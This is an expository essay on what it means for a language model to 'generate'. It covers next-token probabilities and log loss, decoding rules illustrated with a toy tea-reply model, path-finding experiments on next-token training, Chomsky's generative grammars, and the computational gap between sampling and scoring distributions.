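# What It Means for a Language Model to Generate: Formal Definitions and What They Imply

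## What a language model computes, and what a definition of generation must capture

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Most people encounter one in a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, where it is usually said to *generate* replies, summaries and code. Engineers also use the verb for programs that produce images, music or protein sequences. The word doesn't need a more precise meaning in everyday use.

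Arguments about language models need a definition of generation. One familiar argument starts from the premise that a language model "only predicts" the next word and concludes that it understands nothing. Another starts from the premise that the model "creates" text nobody had written before and concludes that it must understand something. Both premises describe the same program doing the same arithmetic. Whether either premise is true, and whether it has any bearing on understanding, depends on what "predict" and "generate" mean, but people who make these arguments seldom define the words.

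### Next-token probabilities

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given any text, called a prefix, the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), gives an example with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The network computes a raw score for each word (1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your", −0.5 for "that"). The softmax function then raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

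That list of numbers is the model's whole output. The probability of a complete text comes from the chain rule, which multiplies the next-token probabilities along the way:

p(x1, x2, …, xT) = p(x1) × p(x2 | x1) × … × p(xT | x1, …, xT−1)

The bar means "given". The rule is a law of probability and requires no assumptions about language. Tewari (2025) points out in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* that a modelling assumption enters only when the model conditions on a limited number of recent tokens instead of the whole prefix.

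A toy model makes this easy to check by hand. Suppose it covers replies to an offer of tea, and only three strings have any probability: "no thanks" with 0.40, "yes please" with 0.32 and "yes thanks" with 0.28. Only one string begins with "no", so the first token is "no" with probability 0.40. Two begin with "yes", so that token gets 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.60. After "no" the only possible continuation is "thanks", with probability 1. After "yes", the probability of "please" is 0.32 / 0.60, or about 0.533, and that of "thanks" is 0.28 / 0.60, about 0.467. Every reply stops after two tokens. (A real model has a special token that marks the end.)

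| String | First token | Second token, given the first | Product | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no thanks | 0.40 | 1.000 | 0.40 | 1.32 |
| yes please | 0.60 | 0.533 | 0.32 | 1.64 |
| yes thanks | 0.60 | 0.467 | 0.28 | 1.84 |

### Where the numbers come from

The last column gives the log loss, which training tries to reduce. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program runs through an enormous body of text. At each position, it computes the log loss by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if the model gave that token probability 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. On "yes please", the toy model's loss is 0.74 bits for the first token and 0.91 for the second, or 1.64 in total if they are added before rounding. Because logarithms turn products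 into sums, this total is also the negative base-2 logarithm of 0.32, the product of the two token probabilities. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss.

If people really answer the offer of tea in the proportions 40, 32 and 28 per cent, the toy model's average loss is 1.569 bits per reply, and no other assignment of probabilities does better. Equal thirds would give a loss of 1.585 bits. So log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the text. It contains no term for truth, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that this kind of training has no way to enforce that what the model writes is correct.

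During pretraining, the prefix contains only true tokens from the training text, whatever the model predicts. Suppose the text is "no thanks" and the toy model gives "yes" the higher probability at the first position. The error increases the loss, but the program still puts the true token "no" into the prefix before the model computes the next distribution. This is called teacher forcing. When the model writes, there is no true text to use, so the tokens it has already produced become context for the next one. Tewari notes that this mismatch between training and writing, known as exposure bias, can degrade the output. One remedy is scheduled sampling, which replaces more and more of the true tokens with the model's own as training goes on.

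### Four requests to one model

The same small table of probabilities can answer quite different requests.

Someone might give a language model the beginning of a text and ask for the next word. Suppose a colleague has written down a reply that starts with "yes". The model's best guess for the second word is "please", with probability 0.533. The guess is right if "please" is the second word of the written reply.

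The request might also be for a label. Suppose noise on a phone line hides the first word of a reply, so that only "thanks" is audible, and we want to label the reply "accept" or "refuse". The strings that end in "thanks" have a total probability of 0.68, and "no thanks" accounts for 0.40 of it, so the probability of a refusal is 0.40 / 0.68, or about 0.59. Whether the label is correct again depends on a fact about the speaker. With a full-sized model, the usual method is to put the label last. Jurafsky and Martin prompt the model with "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token.

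A third person has a finished string and wants its score, the probability the model assigns to it. The chain rule gives 0.60 × 0.467 = 0.28 for "yes thanks" and zero for "thanks yes". Scoring requires no guessing or choosing, and the answer is the same every time.

Finally, someone may ask for a reply where none exists yet. The system then needs a decoding rule as well as the probabilities. A decoding rule is a procedure that turns the probabilities into a string. One such rule uses random numbers between 0 and 1. For the first word, numbers below 0.40 correspond to "no" and the rest to "yes", so a draw of 0.71 gives "yes". For the next word, numbers below 0.533 correspond to "please", so a draw of 0.20 completes "yes please". Over many runs, the rule produces that string about 32 per cent of the time. If the draws had produced "no thanks" instead, there would be no true reply to compare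 it with.

This last request is the one people ordinarily call generation. But the model performs the same computation for the first request and the last, taking a prefix and returning a distribution. We therefore can't tell how generating differs from predicting by examining that step alone.

### After pretraining

The toy model's probabilities match a body of text. A chat assistant's do not, or not simply, because developers keep training it after the text-prediction stage. They do this because a model trained only to predict text may continue a request instead of answering it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, quote an early model that received the request "Translate to French: The small dog" and produced "The small dog crossed the road," which is a reasonable continuation but useless as an answer.

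Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorts post-training into three methods. Instruction tuning keeps the log loss but changes the data to requests paired with good responses. It adjusts the model token by token towards each supplied response. Preference tuning adjusts the model according to how whole responses compare, after a person or another model sees alternative responses to the same request and marks the better one.

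The newest of the three is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an openly documented post-training recipe. The procedure samples a response from the model, checks it with a fixed program, and assigns a reward of 10 if it passes and 0 if it fails. For a school mathematics problem, the program extracts the final number and compares it with the known answer. For an instruction with a constraint, it tests whether the response meets the constraint. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from where it started. Training on roughly 30,000 such prompts raised the score of the smaller of two models in the paper's main comparison from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent on a test of school mathematics, while the larger stayed at 93.5. The gains were modest, but the method has since become more important, and Lambert now calls reinforcement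 learning "a load-bearing component" of training at the frontier.

Lambert shows how to derive the distribution that best trades reward against drift. Each string's old probability is multiplied by *e* to the power of its reward divided by β, where β sets the strength of the penalty, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. In the toy model, suppose a checker awards 1 to replies that contain "please" and 0 to the others, and β is 1. Then "yes please" rises from 0.32 to 0.56, while "no thanks" falls to 0.26 and "yes thanks" to 0.18. The result is still a language model, because it has a next-token distribution after every prefix and the chain rule still holds. But 0.56 is no longer an estimate of how often people say "yes please", so anyone who wants to call it a prediction needs to explain what it predicts.

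### What existing definitions share

Tewari collects definitions of generative AI and generative models from Wikipedia, an MIT news article and two technical textbooks, and looks for what recurs. He finds five elements:

- The system has access to training data.
- The outputs can be of several kinds, such as text, images, audio or video.
- They resemble the training data.
- They are new, in that they do not duplicate it.
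- A user may be able to control them, for instance through a prompt.

Jurafsky and Martin describe the ordinary text generator as a predictive model plus repeated sampling. The MIT article instead contrasts generation with prediction, saying that a generative model creates new data "rather than making a prediction about a specific dataset". That contrast seems doubtful given the account of language models above.

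Tewari also observes that none of the shared elements explicitly refers to probability, but not every definition he quotes leaves it out. Kevin Murphy's textbook *Probabilistic Machine Learning* begins by defining a generative model as a probability distribution. Simon Prince, in *Understanding Deep Learning*, treats probabilistic models as only a subset of generative ones, though he also asks for "similar statistics to the training data", which is hard to spell out without frequencies. Tewari's observation still seems right on the main point, because one can ask for acceptable new outputs without asking for them in any particular proportions. He uses this to motivate a theory in which a learner plays a game against an adversary.

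Some elements matter less than others. Control is explicitly optional, and Murphy's example of sampling new faces from a model of face images involves no instruction. Training data is less obviously optional, but the toy model has none. Its three probabilities are stipulated, and it produces "yes please" by the same steps a trained model would use. It would be odd to say that only the trained model generates. Training data matters to the definition mainly because outputs are supposed to resemble it without repeating it.

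### Tests for a definition

A useful definition should therefore separate generating from labelling and from copying, hold across different architectures, and settle when an output is wrong.

Labelling is hard to exclude from a definition of generation, because a language model that answers "positive" to a question about a film review produces that token the same way it produces any other. Jurafsky and Martin treat labelling as a special case of writing text in response to a prompt, and this works well as engineering. But if every emitted token counts as generation, then so does the output of a spam filter that prints "spam", and the word no longer distinguishes generation from prediction. The definition needs another criterion, and two candidates are the number of possible answers and whether there is a single correct one.

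A definition of generation based only on the distribution of outputs cannot always distinguish generating from copying. Suppose a program picks a reply at random from an archive of 100 replies to the offer of tea, of which 40 are "no thanks", 32 are "yes please" and 28 are "yes thanks", and prints it. Its outputs have exactly the same distribution as the toy model's, although it only replays its records. Requiring new outputs would not separate the two programs either, because all three strings the toy model can produce are in the archive.

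Because a definition of generation must not depend on a model's architecture, it cannot include the next-token step. Of the five families of generative model Tewari surveys, only the autoregressive family, which includes nearly all large language models, builds its output element by element from conditional probabilities. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in stages. Generative adversarial networks pass noise through a network once and provide no way to compute the probability of the output. Tewari argues that nobody would define prediction as something deep neural networks do, and that generation should also be defined without reference to them.

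A definition of generation must also say what counts as an error. A prediction can be judged by how close it is to a true value, but when a generated string has no existing text to match, the definition has to supply the standard. The standard could be membership in a set of acceptable strings, in which case "thanks yes" is a mistake and "yes thanks" is not. It could be a checker of the kind that *Tulu 3* uses, where one is available. Or it could be frequency, which applies only to the long run of outputs. These standards can disagree. A program that answers every offer of tea with "no thanks" never gives an unacceptable reply, but the frequencies of its replies are far from those of people's replies.

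## Generation as prediction plus a decoding rule

The definition closest to engineering practice treats a generator as a next-token distribution paired with a decoding rule. A program runs the two in a loop. The model returns probabilities for the next token, the rule picks a token, and the program appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back to the model. The loop ends when the rule picks the end marker or the text reaches a set length.

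Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, give a formal version in their survey of methods for getting text out of trained models. A generation model, for them, is a function g. It takes an input x, a language model p_θ and any extra settings φ, and returns a probability distribution over whole output strings:

g(y | x; p_θ, φ)

Generating means drawing a string y from that distribution. A generator may also be deterministic, always producing the same string for the same input and settings.

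This function is broader than the token loop because it isn't defined in terms of tokens. In one of the survey's examples, a short program prompts a model to prove a theorem five times by contradiction and five times by induction, then to pick the best of the ten proofs. The whole program counts as a generator, and it calls the token loop eleven times.

The function also contains no standard of success, so Welleck and colleagues add one separately. They assume the user has some measure of how acceptable an output is, and call a generator ideal if its output distribution is as close as possible to one proportional to acceptability. They admit that in practice we usually don't know how to measure acceptability.

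### One model, several generators

The toy model of replies to an offer of tea shows how much the decoding rule matters. It gives "no thanks" a probability of 0.40, "yes please" 0.32 and "yes thanks" 0.28.

Greedy decoding takes the likeliest token at each step. The first token is "yes", with probability 0.60, and the second is "please", with 0.533, so the output is "yes please", which has a probability of only 0.32. Exact search compares whole strings and returns "no thanks", with 0.40. Greedy decoding misses it because two replies start with "yes", and their combined probability makes "yes" the likeliest first token. Beam search, a compromise between the two, keeps the k best partial strings at each step. With k = 2 it keeps both "no" and "yes", so it finds "no thanks".

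Ancestral sampling is the usual name for the random-number rule described earlier, which returns the three replies in the model's own proportions.

Other rules adjust the probabilities before drawing. Temperature sampling divides the model's raw scores by a number T before the softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 1 this is ancestral sampling, and as T approaches 0 it becomes greedy decoding. Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens. If S is the set of tokens it keeps after the prefix w, the new probability of a token a in S is

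q(a | w) = p(a | w) / Σ p(b | w), summing over every b in S

and every other token gets zero. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, uses the same formula with a different set. It goes down the list from the likeliest token and stops as soon as the running total reaches a threshold:

S = the smallest set of likeliest tokens with Σ p(b | w) ≥ threshold

Suppose four candidate words have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Top-k with k = 2 keeps the first two words and rescales their probabilities to 0.57 and 0.43. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps three, because the first two add up to only 0.77. The number of words nucleus sampling keeps varies from step to step, and is small when a few words have most of the probability.

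Here are the probabilities of the three replies to the offer of tea under five rules:

| Decoding rule | no thanks | yes please | yes thanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact search, or beam search with k = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ancestral sampling | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.55 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Nucleus sampling at this threshold can never produce the most common reply, "no thanks", because "yes" alone already exceeds 0.55 at the first step. Lowering the temperature also makes "no thanks" rarer, because it favours likely tokens rather than likely text, despite how people usually describe it.

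All five generators use the same predictor, with the same log loss. A claim about what "the model" outputs is therefore often a claim about the predictor and decoding rule together.

### Why the likeliest text is often poor text

Experience with real models suggests that exact search is not the ideal decoding rule and that the other rules are more than faster substitutes for it. Welleck and colleagues report that when Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) ran exact search on machine-translation models, the most probable translation was often the empty string.

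A string's probability is a product of numbers below one, so it shrinks with length. If a correct translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.012. If the model also gives a probability of 0.02 to stopping immediately, the empty string is more probable than the correct translation.

*Generation*, a chapter of 2023 university course notes on language processing, explains why the most probable output may also be a copy of the input. A sentence can be copied in only one way, while the probability of responding to it is split among many possible responses. A few examples of copying in the training data can therefore be enough to make the copy more probable than any single response.

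Even without such flaws, the most likely string may be unlike almost everything the model usually produces. Welleck and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but it has almost no chance of occurring. They also mention a second explanation, that the top string in a large model has so little probability that small estimation errors determine which string ranks first.

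Pure (or ancestral) sampling has the opposite weakness of sometimes choosing absurd continuations. A softmax never outputs zero, so every absurd continuation keeps some probability, and according to the course notes, models give such continuations too much. The notes reproduce two outputs that Holtzman and colleagues obtained from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, for the same prompt about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university, while pure sampling turned the unicorns into cattle that say "Lunch, marge." Top-k and nucleus sampling cut off the unlikely tail of the distribution but leave some variety.

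In his doctoral dissertation, *Interpretation Errors*, Holtzman (2023) attributes this kind of failure to people treating probability as correctness. In his view, the models do what they were trained to do quite well, and the experimenters misunderstand what that was. This seems right for the coin and the copy, but it is less convincing for the tail of absurd continuations, where the model's probabilities are themselves wrong.

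The best decoding rule depends on the task. Random sampling can help with a request for a joke, but not with a request for the 123,456,789th digit of π, an example from the course notes that has only one right answer. Welleck and colleagues cite a comparison on Llama 2 models in which no rule was clearly best for open-ended text, although temperature sampling usually did best on translation and code.

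### Every source of strings has a next-token description

So a next-token distribution plus a decoding rule yields a source of strings. The converse also holds. Take any source that produces finite strings with fixed probabilities, and let P(w) be the total probability of the strings that begin with w. Then define

p(a | w) = P(wa) / P(w)

for every prefix w that can occur, with the end marker counted as a token. If we multiply these fractions along a string, each numerator cancels the next denominator, and what remains is the probability of the string. Sampling token by token from p therefore reproduces the source exactly. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this the chain-rule defence of next-token prediction, because it applies to any distribution one can imagine.

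A next-token distribution can also describe human writers. Suppose a columnist writes her last line first and revises the opening six times. If we assign a probability to each column she might submit, some next-token distribution yields the same columns with the same probabilities. Assigning those probabilities is a large assumption, though people make a similar one when they talk about the distribution of human text. Her habit of starting from the end affects the probabilities but not the form of the description, since the probability of her first word already reflects the endings she might have in mind.

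Text has a left-to-right factorisation whether it comes from someone who planned it or from a program that did not. We therefore cannot infer a lack of planning from the factorisation, or infer that a model writes as humans do because it can match human text in this form.

The result guarantees that the right next-token distribution exists, but not that a network of a given size can compute it or that training will produce one that does.

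### Hard cases for the definition

Under the loop definition, the spam filter that prints "spam" counts as generating text, which is a mistake if "generate" is supposed to contrast with "classify". The filter returns probabilities for its labels, greedy decoding picks the most probable one, and the loop stops. Requiring longer outputs wouldn't exclude the filter, because it could print one of two fixed sentences instead of one of two words.

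Greedy decoding is another test of the definition, since it involves no chance. The definition counts it as generation, and I think that is correct in any engineering use of the word.

 

Excluding decoding at temperature zero from the definition of generation would require an arbitrary cutoff. At a temperature of 0.01, the toy model returns "yes please" in all but about one reply in 630,000, and it would be strange to count this as generation but not count the same model's output at temperature zero.

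A lookup table is a harder case. Suppose a program turns the archive of 100 recorded replies into a table of how often each token follows each prefix. Running the loop on this table only replays the archive, so the definition is wrong to include it if generating has to be more than copying. The definition does not mention storage, so it includes such a table even for real text, where the table would be too large to build. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prefixes of ten tokens, and Tewari notes that the number of stored probabilities grows exponentially with the length of the context.

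Diffusion language models create the opposite problem. In the version easiest to picture, the starting noise is a row of blanks. The model returns a distribution for every blank at once rather than for a next token, the program fills in some of the blanks, and the process repeats until none are left.

In the toy model, the first word is "no" with probability 0.40 and the second is "please" with probability 0.32. If the program fills both blanks at once and independently, it produces "no please" about 13 per cent of the time, though the toy model never gives that reply. It also produces "yes thanks" most often, with probability 0.41, though that was the rarest of the toy model's three replies. Filling one blank per round avoids the problem in any order. If the program fills the second blank first, it picks "thanks" with probability 0.68 and then "no" with probability 0.40 / 0.68, so "no thanks"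 still has probability 0.40. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) describes the same trade-off in mask-filling models, which are closely related to diffusion models. Treating all positions as independent allows parallel output but can hurt performance, which led researchers to models that fill in the blanks over several rounds.

The loop definition wrongly excludes these systems, because they produce replies when asked. It can be repaired by letting the model return distributions for any blanks in a partial string and letting the decoding rule choose which blanks to fill. The ordinary loop is then the case where the only available blank is the next one. This repair is better than using the chain rule to give a diffusion model's outputs a next-token description, because the columnist's outputs have such a description too, and the definition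 would no longer describe a mechanism.

### When a model reads its own output

The loop turns every pick into input, so mistakes can build up. Suppose that a task has exactly one correct response of L tokens, and that after any correct prefix the model picks a wrong token with probability ε. The chance of a fully correct response is then

(1 − ε)^L

With ε = 0.01 and 200 tokens, the chance of at least one error exceeds 0.86. Yann LeCun and others have used this argument against language models that generate text token by token.

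The calculation assumes that any departure from the one correct response makes the whole output wrong. That is plausible when the model is writing a string of digits but not when it is writing a letter, where many continuations are acceptable. The calculation also describes only the first error. After that, exposure bias may make the model's choices worse than ε suggests. For example, a model that has just written "cattle" in a story about unicorns has to continue a text unlike those it trained on.

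Bachmann and Nagarajan object that the argument assumes an accurate next-token predictor. If the model is right 99 per cent of the time at each step, it has learned the task, and a program around it might check for errors and backtrack. They are more interested in whether teacher forcing, which trains the model on true prefixes, can fail to produce an accurate predictor.

### The path-finding experiment

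Their task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a start node. The model receives a shuffled list of the graph's edges, the start node, and a goal node at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from start to goal. In one of Frydenlund's examples, the start node is 4 and the arms are 4–8–2–7, 4–9–1–3 and 4–5–10–6. If the goal is 7, the answer is "4 8 2 7".

Only the first step away from the start requires a choice, and the easy way to make it is to work backwards, from 7 to 2 and from 2 to 8. During training, however, the model is given the true prefix. When it has to predict the 2, it already has "4 8" and can look up the edge that starts with 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned the shortcut, only the token for the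 first step could still teach it to trace the path backwards.

They trained each model on 200,000 examples and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the percentage of paths that GPT-2 large got fully correct. Path lengths include the start node.

| Graph | Standard training | Dummy tokens in place of true prefix | Path written in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
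| 2 arms, 20 nodes | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With standard training, accuracy was about the same as picking an arm at random. A small transformer trained from scratch and Mamba, which has a different architecture, gave similar results on graphs with up to ten arms.

Two further tests suggest that the failure came from training rather than from the generation loop. When given the correct first step, the small transformer completed the path almost perfectly, even on paths of 40 nodes, so errors were hardly accumulating. When given a random first step, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95 per cent of the time on graphs with up to ten arms, whether or not it led to the goal. They had learned to follow edges but not to choose an arm, so they went wrong at the first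 choice, before any mistake of their own could mislead them. Backtracking alone could not recover a plan the models had never learned.

Writing the path from goal to start (last column) uses the same next-token training and the same loop, and it almost always worked. So the failure depends on both the training method and the order in which the path is written. The dummy-token method, which hides the true answer from the model during training, is less reliable. It failed on the two hardest graphs, and Mamba learned nothing from it.

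Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels might fail to learn plot twists for the same reason, since a novelist often has to decide how a conflict resolves before writing it. They didn't test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

### Replies

Frydenlund reproduced the failure and found that a model still failed when it had to output only the first step, with no later nodes on which to use the shortcut. The shortcut therefore does harm indirectly, by using up the later tokens and leaving the model too little to learn from. When each arm's edges were kept together and the question came before the graph, every training run succeeded on graphs with two to five arms. This is weak evidence, though, because the model can then find the right first step by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal.

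Frydenlund (2025) gives the stronger reply in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*. Replacing some of the true tokens in the prefix with masks or random nodes made the task learnable for an ordinary next-token model. So did listing each arm's edges in order while mixing the arms together, which leaves the true prefixes intact. Frydenlund calls the original claim "unfounded, or at least extremely limited", and argues that a model needs to learn the backward search in pieces, but complete true prefixes remove the need to learn those pieces.

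The masking result fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's diagnosis fairly well, since masking works by withholding part of the true answer. The result with ordered edges is harder to explain with their diagnosis. Both kinds of fix worked less well as the graphs grew. I think the exchange still supports a narrower claim, that next-token training can fail completely on an easy problem and that small changes to the problem or the data can fix the failure.

 

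Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, changed the training target instead, so that models learn to predict several upcoming tokens from each true prefix. Developers have also used this method in large models such as DeepSeek-V3. On two-arm graphs with five nodes per path, accuracy with next-token training stayed at 50 per cent however much data the models received. Training them to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100 per cent with half a million examples.

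They also built a task without the shortcut, using a tree that branches at every step so that the previous node never determines the next one. On this task, next-token training improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token training still did better in most settings, so avoiding the shortcut explains only part of its advantage. Their analysis of a simplified two-layer transformer suggests that the extra target gives the first layer a direct signal to attend to the goal, and the second layer can then step backwards from there.

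Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of training from that of the decoding loop by discarding the extra predictions at test time and having every model write one token at a time. On a logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4 per cent with next-token training to 87.5 per cent with seven-token training. The models were small, most with about 16 million parameters, so the results don't show what a frontier model can plan.

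## Generating, recognising and scoring: three abilities that can come apart

The loop definition describes a mechanism that runs and produces text. Linguists also use "generate" in a technical sense that involves no running mechanism. In Noam Chomsky's usage, a grammar generates a language by specifying which strings belong to it and what structure each one has.

### Grammars that define sets

Suppose a grammar has a start symbol S and two rules, "replace S with ab" and "replace S with aSb". Using the longer rule twice and then the shorter one gives S, aSb, aaSbb, aaabbb. The rules can build every string of one or more a's followed by the same number of b's, and no others. That set of strings is the language the grammar generates.

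The grammar doesn't specify which rule to apply at each step. According to *The prehistory of generative grammar and Chomsky’s debt to Emil Post*, such a system only defines a set. It isn't an algorithm in the usual sense, because it takes no input and returns no output. The logician Emil Post developed rewriting systems of this kind around 1920 to give logic a rigorous mathematical basis. The starting strings were axioms, and the strings built from them were theorems.

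In 1965 Chomsky denied that a generative grammar is a model of a speaker or a hearer. On his account, linguists who say that a grammar generates a sentence are not explaining how anyone would produce it. But in 1957 he had described a grammar as a kind of "device" for producing a language's sentences. According to *On generativity*, a study of the term's history, he and other early writers in the field sometimes seem to use "generate" as a near synonym for "produce".

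Linguists also distinguish weak from strong generation. A grammar weakly generates a set of strings, and strongly generates those strings together with their structures. Suppose one grammar for subtraction extends an expression by adding a minus sign and a digit on the right, and another by adding a digit and a minus sign on the left. Both weakly generate the same chains of subtractions, so no one can distinguish them by their strings alone. But the first groups "8 − 3 − 2" as (8 − 3) − 2, which is 3, and the second groups it as 8 − (3 − 2), which is 7.

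A language model assigns probabilities to strings and attaches no structures to them, so at most it generates weakly. Even weak generation describes it poorly, because a softmax never outputs zero, so under ancestral sampling a model can produce any string of tokens up to its length limit. The set it weakly generates contains every English sentence that fits and every scrambled version of it. Top-k sampling gives a smaller set, but the set changes with k. Good language models differ from bad ones mostly in their probabilities, which Chomsky's notion leaves out.

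### Listing a set and recognising its members

Computability theory, which studies what programs can do given unlimited time, distinguishes two kinds of program for a set of strings. An enumerator prints members of the set one after another and eventually prints every member. A recogniser takes any string and determines in finite time whether it is in the set.

Anyone who has a recogniser can build an enumerator, by going through all strings from the shortest upwards and printing those that pass. The opposite conversion doesn't work in general. With only an enumerator, one can wait for a string to appear and answer yes when it does. But a string outside the set never appears, and no length of waiting justifies a no. (An enumerator that prints an infinite set in order of length avoids the problem, because the wait can end once longer strings start to appear.)

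Alan Turing's halting problem gives a set that a program can list but no program can recognise. The set contains the programs that eventually stop when given their own text as input. A listing program can run the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, printing each program when it stops.

Suppose a recogniser for this set existed. We could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program, loops forever if the recogniser classifies that program as stopping on its own text, and stops otherwise. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so the recogniser cannot exist.

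The most general rewriting systems can generate every set that a program can list, including this one. Some grammars therefore generate, in Chomsky's sense, a language that no machine can recognise, and this result does not depend on any unproved assumption.

Every set with a recogniser also has an enumerator, so there is no such gap in the other direction. But an enumerator that tests strings one at a time may reject an astronomical number of them before it finds the next member. When time is limited, as it is for any actual model, the members of a set can therefore be easy to recognise but hard to produce.

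### Samplers and evaluators

The outputs of a language model have frequencies, so a theory of its abilities has to cover distributions as well as sets. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) defines generators and evaluators for distributions over strings of n bits. A generator, or sampler, is a circuit that takes r uniformly random bits and returns each n-bit string with the right probability. An evaluator is a circuit that takes a string and returns its probability. Both must be efficient, which means their size can grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

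A learner sees samples from an unknown distribution D and has to build a sampler or an evaluator for it. Kearns and colleagues measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between D and the learner's distribution D̂:

KL(D ‖ D̂) = Σ D(y) log [D(y) / D̂(y)], summing over all strings y

With base-2 logarithms, this is the average extra log loss in bits from using D̂ where D is correct. In the toy model of replies to an offer of tea, giving each reply a probability of one third adds 1.585 − 1.569 = 0.016 bits. The distribution of a sampler's outputs has to meet the same criterion as an evaluator. The program that always replies "no thanks" fails because it gives "yes please" a probability of zero, which makes its divergence infinite.

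Tewari explains that anyone with unlimited time can convert a sampler into an evaluator, or an evaluator into a sampler. One way to sample with an evaluator is to list all the strings and give each an interval between 0 and 1 as long as its probability, then draw a random number in that range and return the string whose interval contains it. Rejection sampling avoids the list by proposing strings at random and keeping each with a chance proportional to its probability.

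To score a string x with a sampler g, run g on every possible setting of its random bits and count how often x comes out:

p(x) = (number of r-bit strings b with g(b) = x) / 2^r

A small circuit of OR gates illustrates the count. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. Suppose the circuit takes three random bits, x1, x2 and x3, as inputs and has two outputs, "x1 or x2" and "x2 or x3".

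| Random bits | Output | Probability of that output |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 00 | 1/8 |
| 001 | 01 | 1/8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1/8 |
| 010, 011, 101, 110, 111 | 11 | 5/8 |

Going through eight settings is easy, but a circuit with 300 random bits has about 10^90 settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Listing all n-bit strings also becomes infeasible as n grows, and rejection sampling may need just as many attempts when few strings have any probability. However, these are general methods that work for every distribution, and a particular distribution might allow a faster one.

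### Easy to sample, hard to score

Kearns and colleagues prove that some OR circuits almost certainly have no fast way to score an output, even with at most three inputs per gate. Sampling from such a circuit is easy: flip the random bits and read off the outputs. Scoring an output requires counting the bit settings that produce it. In the small circuit, the probability of 11 is the share of settings that satisfy both "x1 or x2" and "x2 or x3". In a large circuit, the list of conditions can be long, and counting the settings that satisfy all of them is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a fast program can check. This class of counting problems is called #P.

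The proof adds a switch for each condition so that one fixed circuit can represent any list of conditions. For each pair of bits xi and xj, the circuit has an extra random bit z and two outputs, a copy of z and "z or xi or xj". If z is 1, the second output is 1 whatever xi and xj are, so the condition drops out. If z is 0, the second output is 1 only when xi or xj is 1, so the condition applies. Each list of conditions therefore corresponds to an output string whose second outputs are all 1. The probability of that string is the share of settings of the x bits that satisfy the list, divided by 2 to the power of the number of pairs, so an evaluator for this one circuit could count the satisfying settings for any list.

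The result depends on the assumption that some #P problems can't be solved by polynomial-size circuits, even if designers can spend unlimited effort on a separate circuit for each input length. Nobody has proved this, but most complexity theorists believe it.

Kearns and colleagues also prove that a learner can reconstruct the wiring of such a circuit from its outputs, with high probability and in polynomial time. In the small circuit, each output is 0 a quarter of the time, so each gate must have two inputs, both of which have to be 0 for the output to be 0. Both outputs are 0 together an eighth of the time, so the gates have three inputs between them and must share one, which completes the wiring. On a large circuit, the learner has a perfect sampler and a full description of how the output bits depend on one another, but still can't feasibly compute the probability of a given output. A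 learner's inability to score outputs is therefore not evidence that it lacks information about the source.

Recognising is easy for the same circuits. We can test whether an output is possible by setting to 0 every input of a gate that must output 0, setting all other inputs to 1, and checking whether the circuit returns that output. So we can quickly generate a string and tell whether a given string could occur, but we can't quickly compute its probability.

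The difficulty disappears if parity gates, which output 1 when an odd number of their inputs are 1, replace the OR gates. Each output bit then either behaves like a fresh coin flip or is determined by the bits before it. With m coin flips, every possible string has probability 1/2^m. The paper's learner finds this pattern by trying to predict each bit from the earlier ones, and the result works as both a sampler and an evaluator.

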